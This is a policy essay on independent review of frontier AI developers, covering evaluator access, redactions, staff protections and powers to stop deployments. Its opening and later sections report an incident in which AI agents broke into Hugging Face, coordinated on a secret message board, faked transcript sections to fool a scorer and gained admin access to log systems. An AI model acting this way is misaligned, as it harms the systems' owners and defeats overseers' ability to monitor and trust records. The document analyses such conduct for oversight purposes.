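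The later visits made a big difference to what the investigators learned. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a search for any agent that had used the secret message board. If they had stopped after two days, they would have studied mainly the agents that OpenAI already suspected. They had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was a project stage, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

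OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period of 7 to 13 July, when nearly all of the transcripts were produced. The investigators could not examine the improvised message boards that agents had been using since May, or the agents' continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

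Wijk and colleagues also could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to search training data for similar incidents. Without these steps, it is hard to know whether the model's behaviour in July was a one-off or a pattern it had learned.

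The investigators could not have read everything even with more time. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a single million-token transcript, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

So AI agents did most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Wijk and colleagues checked some of it by hand but expected that errors remained.

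The investigators had a better check on whether their data was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Future investigators could use random samples to check the analysis too, by having people read some transcripts in full and count what the AI analysts missed. They could also give the same transcripts to another developer's model, though two models might make similar mistakes.

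The records were not entirely trustworthy. Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. A developer should keep a copy of its logs where its agents cannot reach it, because later reviewers may otherwise have no reliable records.

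The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

### The embedded arrangements

Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to host evaluators for longer periods. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams.

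Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's final terms with METR were more generous. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Some of that material is dangerous to publish, which justifies redactions but not a veto over the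 whole review. Anthropic said that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms of several. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

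| Arrangement | Staff and duration | What they can examine | Whom they can interview | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; end date unclear | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR | Findings without approval; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
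| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
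| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to external review, because its researchers will mainly help OpenAI's own staff find and fix faults.

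Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of that. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluators' teams.

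OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

That reply is only partly convincing. Nobody has settled the standards, but METR had published a proposal for such assessments in October, and Anthropic had accepted much broader terms a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires only an outside assessment of its controls. The programme may well meet that requirement, but Mowshowitz is right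 that it does not meet Altman's standard.

A narrow assignment can still be useful. Apollo will test four specific claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

All four are important, and a reader can tell what it would mean for one of them to be false. Six people who spend four months at a company without a question to answer might learn less.

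The METR arrangement at OpenAI is easier to criticise on this point, because METR can set its own priorities only within the largest training run. That run is a sensible place to look for bad habits that a model picks up in training. But July's attack happened in a cybersecurity test, and an assessment limited to that run could miss a badly designed test elsewhere.

Anthropic's terms also have a gap, since METR cannot see model architecture. This matters for safety because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR would probably notice from the transcripts, but it might struggle to explain how much the monitors were missing.

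Anthropic compares METR's role to that of supervisors who work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot tell its supervisors to leave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, before it signed these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

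Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

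Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three fired researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

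OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI did not specify the breach in its full statement, which Financial Express published in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private.

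Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have records that it cannot fairly publish, and any company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. But if OpenAI's account is right, the company could have told Korbak privately, in writing, which messages broke which rule.

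The effect on other staff may be much the same whichever account is right. An OpenAI engineer who has read both still does not know what she can safely tell METR, and saying nothing is the easiest way to protect her job. The three researchers warned of this chilling effect in their letter.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull away from METR. OpenAI did not pull away completely, since METR was one of the four organisations it signed with in November. However, the terms for Apollo give OpenAI a lot of control over conversations. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who wanted to report her own manager would be unlikely to accept that.

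Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers at least find out that something is missing. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what someone has told the evaluators, and on a small team it may not be hard to guess who.

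### What Anthropic redacted

The best example so far of a dispute over redaction involves a report METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR had studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, under an arrangement separate from the embedded one.

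METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that much of the speed-up came from using AI to improve AI. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months. But it warned that its view had changed during the work and that it might be overstating the speed-up.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR complained that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than METR considered ideal.

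Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they were made because the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and because publishing those details could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

The roadmap argument is serious. If the report had described a technique that doubled the speed of research, every competitor could have tried it, and a safety review should not have that effect. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason, because it covers almost anything a company would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic was also preparing that month to sell shares to the public, so it had a large financial interest in what people believed about its progress.

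Anthropic let METR publish the embarrassing finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so it does not seem to have used the redactions simply to hide criticism. But nobody outside the two organisations could check whether each deleted passage was a trade secret or part of a roadmap, and Anthropic made the final decision about its own deletions.

Reviewers could also publish an estimate of a technique's effect without describing the technique. METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. Publishing rough ranges for those shares would have shown the public a good deal about where the acceleration was coming from, while revealing much less to competitors than a description of the methods would. Even a rough range could encourage a competitor to invest in the same area, so some loss of secrecy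 is unavoidable.

The August report on the Hugging Face attack handled a similar problem better. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, when the private version had more than 100. But Wijk and colleagues paraphrased much of what they could not quote and marked the paraphrases. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly how much to discount the report, whereas readers of METR's November report know only that a lot is missing.

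### The Huawei centre

Britain dealt for years with the same problems at Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that it trusted much less. Huawei supplied equipment for British phone and broadband networks, and officials worried that flaws in it could let attackers in. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers examined Huawei's products, including their source code.

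Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the government vetted them to a high level of security clearance. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's employees were checking Huawei's products, and wanted GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, to employ the staff instead. A government review kept the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly to preserve their access to the company's code and engineers, but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments.

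An Oversight Board began work in 2014. The chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, later chaired it. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and British telecoms companies. Each year an accounting firm audited whether Huawei's centre operated independently of the company's headquarters, and the board published a report.

The board's reports were blunt, even though Huawei was paying for the centre. In July 2018 the board said that it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security from Huawei's equipment, and it blamed weaknesses in the company's engineering. In March 2019 it said that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had raised the year before, and that it had seen nothing to give it confidence in the company's plan to fix them. The board also reported that the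 National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

Access to source code was of limited use because, for many products, the centre's engineers could not confirm that the code Huawei gave them matched the software running in British networks. AI reviewers could have the same difficulty if a developer, by mistake or on purpose, showed them a different version of the coding agent from the one its staff use. To detect this, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of each model when deploying it, and the reviewer could compare that with the fingerprint of the model under review. Logs need similar protection. Wijk and colleagues had to rely partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had not removed anything from their transcripts.

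The centre gave the details of individual flaws to Huawei and the British companies that used its equipment, while the public reports described the problems more generally. Readers could learn that the engineering was poor without learning how to attack a phone network. This is strong evidence that a review body can keep technical details secret and still publish a harsh verdict.

Huawei's case does not prove that frontier developers would accept the same treatment. Huawei needed to persuade British customers and officials that its equipment was safe, so withdrawing from the centre would have hurt its business in Britain. It also faced a government that had its own experts and chaired the centre's oversight board.

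### Rules for settling disputes

Developers and evaluators could solve some of these problems in their contracts, without waiting for a law. The most useful change would be to take the final decision on redactions away from the developer.

Suppose an arbitrator, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, reads the full report in confidence. The developer has ten working days to mark the passages it wants removed and give the permitted category for each. The categories could include customers' data, instructions that would help an attacker, and methods that would help a competitor build more capable models. The arbitrator then has another ten days to rule on the marked passages, and the evaluator can publish the rest immediately. If a passage is sensitive but readers need it to judge a safety claim, the arbitrator could order a substitute, such as a range in place of an exact figure.

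The American government has a comparable system for official secrets. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who asked can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has members from several departments. In its first two decades, the panel released at least some additional material from most of the documents it ruled on. This suggests that an organisation left to judge its own secrets will keep too many. It does not mean that most official secrets are unjustified, since people presumably appeal when they think an agency's case is weak.

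An arbitrator's mistaken ruling could permanently expose a trade secret, so the developer should be able to go to court before the disputed passage is published. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to dispute a redaction, so the arbitrator should review every redaction, whether or not the evaluator complains.

Evaluators also need a standard way to report what they could not examine. The evaluator would record a finding of "could not assess" and state the safety question, the evidence it asked for, the developer's reason for refusing, and the effect on its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues also want verifiers to explain how any exclusions limit the result. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators could not run the main model, so such a finding might have covered whether the model would behave the same way in other tests.

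If an evaluator doesn't report what it could not assess, readers may take the silence as approval. Reporting this would force a developer that wants to claim its agents are safe to either open its records or have the gap published. The evaluator should also have to give the date of each request, because otherwise a careless team could write "could not assess" about something it never asked to see.

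Tiered reports would give the full evidence to more people without making it public. METR did a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing private reports to four developers before publishing a joint one. But if only the developer receives the private report, nobody else can check the public summary against it. A government tester such as CAISI or UK AISI should also get the full version, and a company whose systems an agent has entered should get the parts about its own systems. For the November report, someone other than METR and Anthropic could then have said whether the deleted evidence supported the conclusions.

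Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and developers would reasonably ask how a government office would protect a roadmap for faster AI research. Officials could read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

Staff who talk to evaluators also need protection. The developer should give employees a short written list of what they cannot tell evaluators, and leave them free to discuss everything else in private. METR's October proposal included private interviews. Before punishing an employee over contact with an evaluator, a developer should give its reasons in writing to that employee and to an independent person who can see the evidence. Under that procedure, OpenAI could have answered Korbak's complaint without publishing anyone's personnel file.

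Existing law is a poor substitute for these protections. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with the relevant authority inside the company. It does not cover reports to an embedded evaluator. An engineer who told METR that her team had switched off a monitor might have to rely on her employer's goodwill, even if her employer had invited METR in to look for disabled monitors.

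## The power to require changes or stop a deployment

An embedded evaluator who finds that a monitor is off can report it, but under the agreements that developers signed in 2026, only the developer can decide to halt the agent that the monitor was supposed to watch. Reviewers in some other fields have more authority, and the possible powers range from giving advice to issuing orders.

Suppose a reviewer finds that a coding agent can reach the internet through a service nobody monitors.

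| Step | What the reviewer can do | Who must act, and how fast | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Advise the developer to block the service | The developer, whenever it chooses | Nothing, unless someone else takes up the advice |
| Require a public reply | Give the same advice and demand an answer | The developer, often within 60 to 90 days | The public learns of the refusal, but the agent keeps running |
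| Set conditions | Allow the agent to run only with the service blocked | The developer, before the agent starts or by a set date | Running the agent anyway breaks a rule or contract |
| Delay | Hold the agent back for a fixed period | The developer waits while the reviewer finishes | An early start breaks the order |
| Stop | Order the developer to switch the agent off | The developer, at once | A court can enforce the order, or a cloud provider can cut the agent off |

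Weaker powers work better when stronger ones exist, because a company that ignores advice may reconsider if an order could follow. Most reviewers cannot give orders, though the European Commission and the commissioners at some English councils can.

### Advice on police AI

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. Its members, who come from outside the force, read proposals for new data tools and advise the chief constable and the elected police commissioner. The committee publishes its minutes, but the chief constable can reject its advice.

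One of the tools the committee reviewed was supposed to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75%. In 2020 they found a coding error, and accuracy fell below 20% once they corrected it. The committee declined to support their plan to continue, and the police never used the tool in operations.

Advice was enough in that case, but the committee was arguing against a tool that plainly did not work. Advice would be less likely to succeed against an accurate tool that the chief constable wanted but the committee thought unfair.

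Marion Oswald, a law professor who has chaired the committee, and her colleagues used its records and interviews to study it for a 2024 report. They supported this kind of independent review but wanted a clearer connection between the committee's advice and what the police then did. Oswald knew the committee well but also had a stake in the report's conclusions.

### Recommendations that need an answer

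The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and major accidents on railways, roads and waterways. It can subpoena records, but it cannot make safety rules, fine a company or ground an aircraft.

When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it and giving reasons for any refusal. The public can read the reply. Private companies that receive NTSB recommendations don't have to respond.

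The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and counts over 80% of them as successfully adopted. That is about twice the rate for the House of Commons committees that Benton and Russell studied. The two figures are not really comparable, because the NTSB decides for itself whether a response is good enough and often asks for a specific technical repair, whereas committees often want a change of policy.

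The rate also does not measure how long adoption takes. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic systems that could stop a train if its driver made a mistake. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. Over those decades, the NTSB investigated more than 150 accidents that such systems could have prevented, in which about 300 people died.

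In August 2026, a similar AI investigator could have told OpenAI to monitor every test and required it to publish a reply by November. That would have been useful, but it would not have stopped any test in the meantime.

### Binding rulings on single posts

Meta's Oversight Board combines two of these steps. If the Board rules that a post on Facebook or Instagram should stay up or come down, Meta normally has seven days to comply. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta has 60 days to reply publicly.

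A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In June 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Both are members of the Board, and the percentage is the Board's own count. Because it includes partial adoption, it could also include recommendations that Meta disagreed with substantially.

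Meta funded the Board through a trust, putting in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust stops Meta from taking money back after an unwelcome ruling, though Meta can decide not to add more. Yoshino and Lemos want review bodies for AI companies to have irrevocable funding and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause.

They think the structure of Meta's Oversight Board could transfer to AI even though the technical questions differ. Its narrow binding power would transfer less well. When the Board orders Meta to take down a post, the post is removed, even though the order does not change the rule that let Meta leave it up. If a reviewer switched off one coding agent, the developer might still be running thousands of copies of the same model in other tests. A binding decision would therefore have to cover every system with the same flaw.

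### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, which the company's outside evaluators cannot do. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, so it is an internal check rather than an external review body.

When OpenAI announced its safety committee's independent role in 2024, the committee and the full board shared the power to delay a release, according to The Decoder. The committee's authority grew in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for several commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a committee that can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist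 Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors get.

In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a model, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. In 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. He said that the committee's requests for information had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

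This is good evidence that the power exists in practice. Even an ordinary question can delay a release if the developer has to answer it first. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has enough support. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they had their own staff. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, but by September it had not named one and had about a month left to do so. No one had said publicly whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes.

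In September OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear from her statement whether the committee had any part in the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. Because of the word "may", it is unclear when the committee has to agree.

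Vague language of this kind is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

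### The June directive

A US government directive recently led to a deployment being stopped, but it is a poor example for review bodies to follow. The Commerce Department issued the directive against foreign users of two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, three days after one of them, Claude Fable 5, was publicly released. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because it could not sort its users by nationality.

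According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

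Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The government eased its restrictions in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. The stop was fast and ended with a specific repair, which is roughly how a stop should work. But barring people by nationality made little sense as a response to the bypass, since an American could have used it too. Developers also had no published threshold for knowing in advance what could trigger such an order.

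### Whether review needs a stop power

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that somebody outside a frontier developer should be able to stop it. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while there is still time to change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to use that ability. At most AI companies, outsiders can only ask, warn or publish, so they have no control by this definition.

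A strong version of the argument concludes that review without a stop power is not oversight at all. It has four premises:

1. Oversight must be able to change what an organisation does.
2. A developer will sometimes go ahead despite a serious warning.
3. Publicity, customers and courts will not always stop it in time.
4. Some of the resulting harm will be impossible to undo.

The first premise is reasonable, but a reviewer can satisfy it without giving orders. The NTSB has been changing how aircraft, trains and ships operate for more than 50 years without the power to order changes.

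There is good evidence that review bodies need the power to stop a deployment. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. They may not have understood how serious the activity was, but an outside reviewer with the same information could have reached a different conclusion.

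Whether the third premise holds depends on how soon the harm would occur. Publicity might persuade a company to fix a flaw that would cause harm next year, but it is much less useful if an agent could break into another company tomorrow.

The fourth premise, that the harm is irreversible, varies even more from case to case. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could recall a pathogen that had begun to spread. The argument is therefore strongest for severe and fast-moving harms. A public reply might be enough for a model that writes bad code.

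If all four premises hold, they show that a system of review for the most dangerous AI needs a stop power somewhere outside the developer, which the White House Accord does not provide. They do not show that every reviewer needs one. The NTSB performs oversight even though it cannot ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has that power.

A regulator with the power to stop a deployment may not use it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators in China and Europe had done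 so.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give a similar example from banking. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and want someone to review those decisions. Under such a rule, an FAA official would have had to write down why an expected 15 crashes did not justify grounding the aircraft.

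They also propose a useful test for any claim to have a stop power. The organisation should name the person who holds it, give the date it took effect, publish a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power. OpenAI's committee comes close to passing. Kolter chairs it, its present powers date from October 2025, and he has testified to two formal delays. But outsiders cannot check those delays, and the person with the power is still inside OpenAI. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if the idea spreads. The paper's examples from other industries illustrate the plan but do not prove that it would work, as its authors acknowledge.

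A legal power to stop a system is also useless if nobody can physically stop it. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. For informational, economic and social harms, legal authority was more often missing. Two language models classified the incidents, so some labels may be wrong. Incident collections also tend to leave out systems that somebody stopped before they did harm, which would make stops look rarer than they are.

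### Candour

A common objection to stop powers is that people tell investigators more if the investigators cannot punish them. Aviation is good evidence for this. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for pilots to report safety problems, but many pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the system the following year. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The system has collected well over a million reports.

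The NTSB has some protection of this kind too, because nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

But American aviation gets this candour and keeps its stop power by giving the two roles to different organisations. NASA can take pilots' reports in confidence, while the FAA has the authority to ground their aircraft.

An AI law could do the same. An investigator would interview a developer's engineers in confidence and publish findings without naming them. A regulator with the power to stop a deployment could act on the findings, logs and test results, but could not see the interviews or use them to punish anyone.

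The separation would be less secure than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers and some of their teams are very small. Executives might also worry more about a stop than a fine, since a developer could lose far more from a month without its best model than from Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, which is $1 million. Managers would therefore have a reason to discourage frank interviews even if no engineer could be punished. Some candour would probably be lost, but the power to stop a deployment is worth that loss when the system might cause a catastrophe.

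### Evidence, time limits and appeals

A stop power also needs a threshold for using it, a time limit and a way to appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a right to a fast appeal. They also propose publishing every decision to override a stop, with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

A reviewer should be able to order a short stop on little evidence but should need much more to prolong it. Suppose a three-day halt costs a developer $20 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the warning is right. The halt is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right is above 2% ($20 million divided by $1 billion). At the same daily rate, a 30-day halt would cost $200 million, so the chance would have to be above 20%. This calculation assumes that the halt would prevent the damage rather than postpone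 it, and that someone can estimate the damage.

Appeals can be fast. If the FAA suspends a pilot's licence immediately, the pilot has two days to ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency, and the NTSB then has five days to decide. The licence stays suspended in the meantime, which protects passengers if the FAA was right. Appeals by AI developers could follow the same timetable, with a panel of technically trained judges in place of the NTSB.

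Competition makes a stop harder to accept, because a developer that halts may lose ground to others that carry on. OpenAI says its September pause did real damage to its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers could sign contracts that let an outside supervisor stop them. The contracts would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, which would remove much of the disadvantage of signing early. But a developer facing an expensive stop might break its contract or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law will eventually be necessary.

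### When the reviewer runs out of time

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and that the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would, however, have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

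Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She would rather allow a limited extension than grant permission automatically. About a week later, Anthropic proposed a much stronger system, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests.

Without a deadline, an agency could hold back a model indefinitely and never have to justify a refusal, which is a good argument for setting one. But it is difficult to decide what should happen if the deadline passes without a decision.

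Suppose five developers each submit one model a month, or 60 a year in total, and CAISI can review 40. Six of the 60 have a serious flaw, and a review finds such a flaw three-quarters of the time. If CAISI picks models at random, on average it reviews four of the flawed ones and catches three.

Under release by default, one flawed model passes review and two are released without review, so three reach the public. Under delay by default, only the one that passed review does, but 20 models are still waiting at the end of the year, and 18 of them are probably fine. After two years, 40 are waiting and a new submission waits a year for its review.

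CAISI could do better by sorting the models by risk first. Suppose a quick check puts 20 of the 60 models, including five of the six flawed ones, in a high-risk group. CAISI reviews all of these and half of the other 40. High-risk models cannot go ahead without a review, but the others can if time runs out before CAISI reviews them.

| If CAISI has not finished | Flawed models released in the first year | Models waiting after one year |
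|---|---|---|
| The developer can release any model | 3 | 0 |
| The developer must hold every model | 1 | 20 |
| The developer must hold only high-risk models | About 2 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and the mixed rule depends on the quick check being accurate. Developers would also have an incentive to make risky models look routine. But the example shows why using one default for every model is a bad idea.

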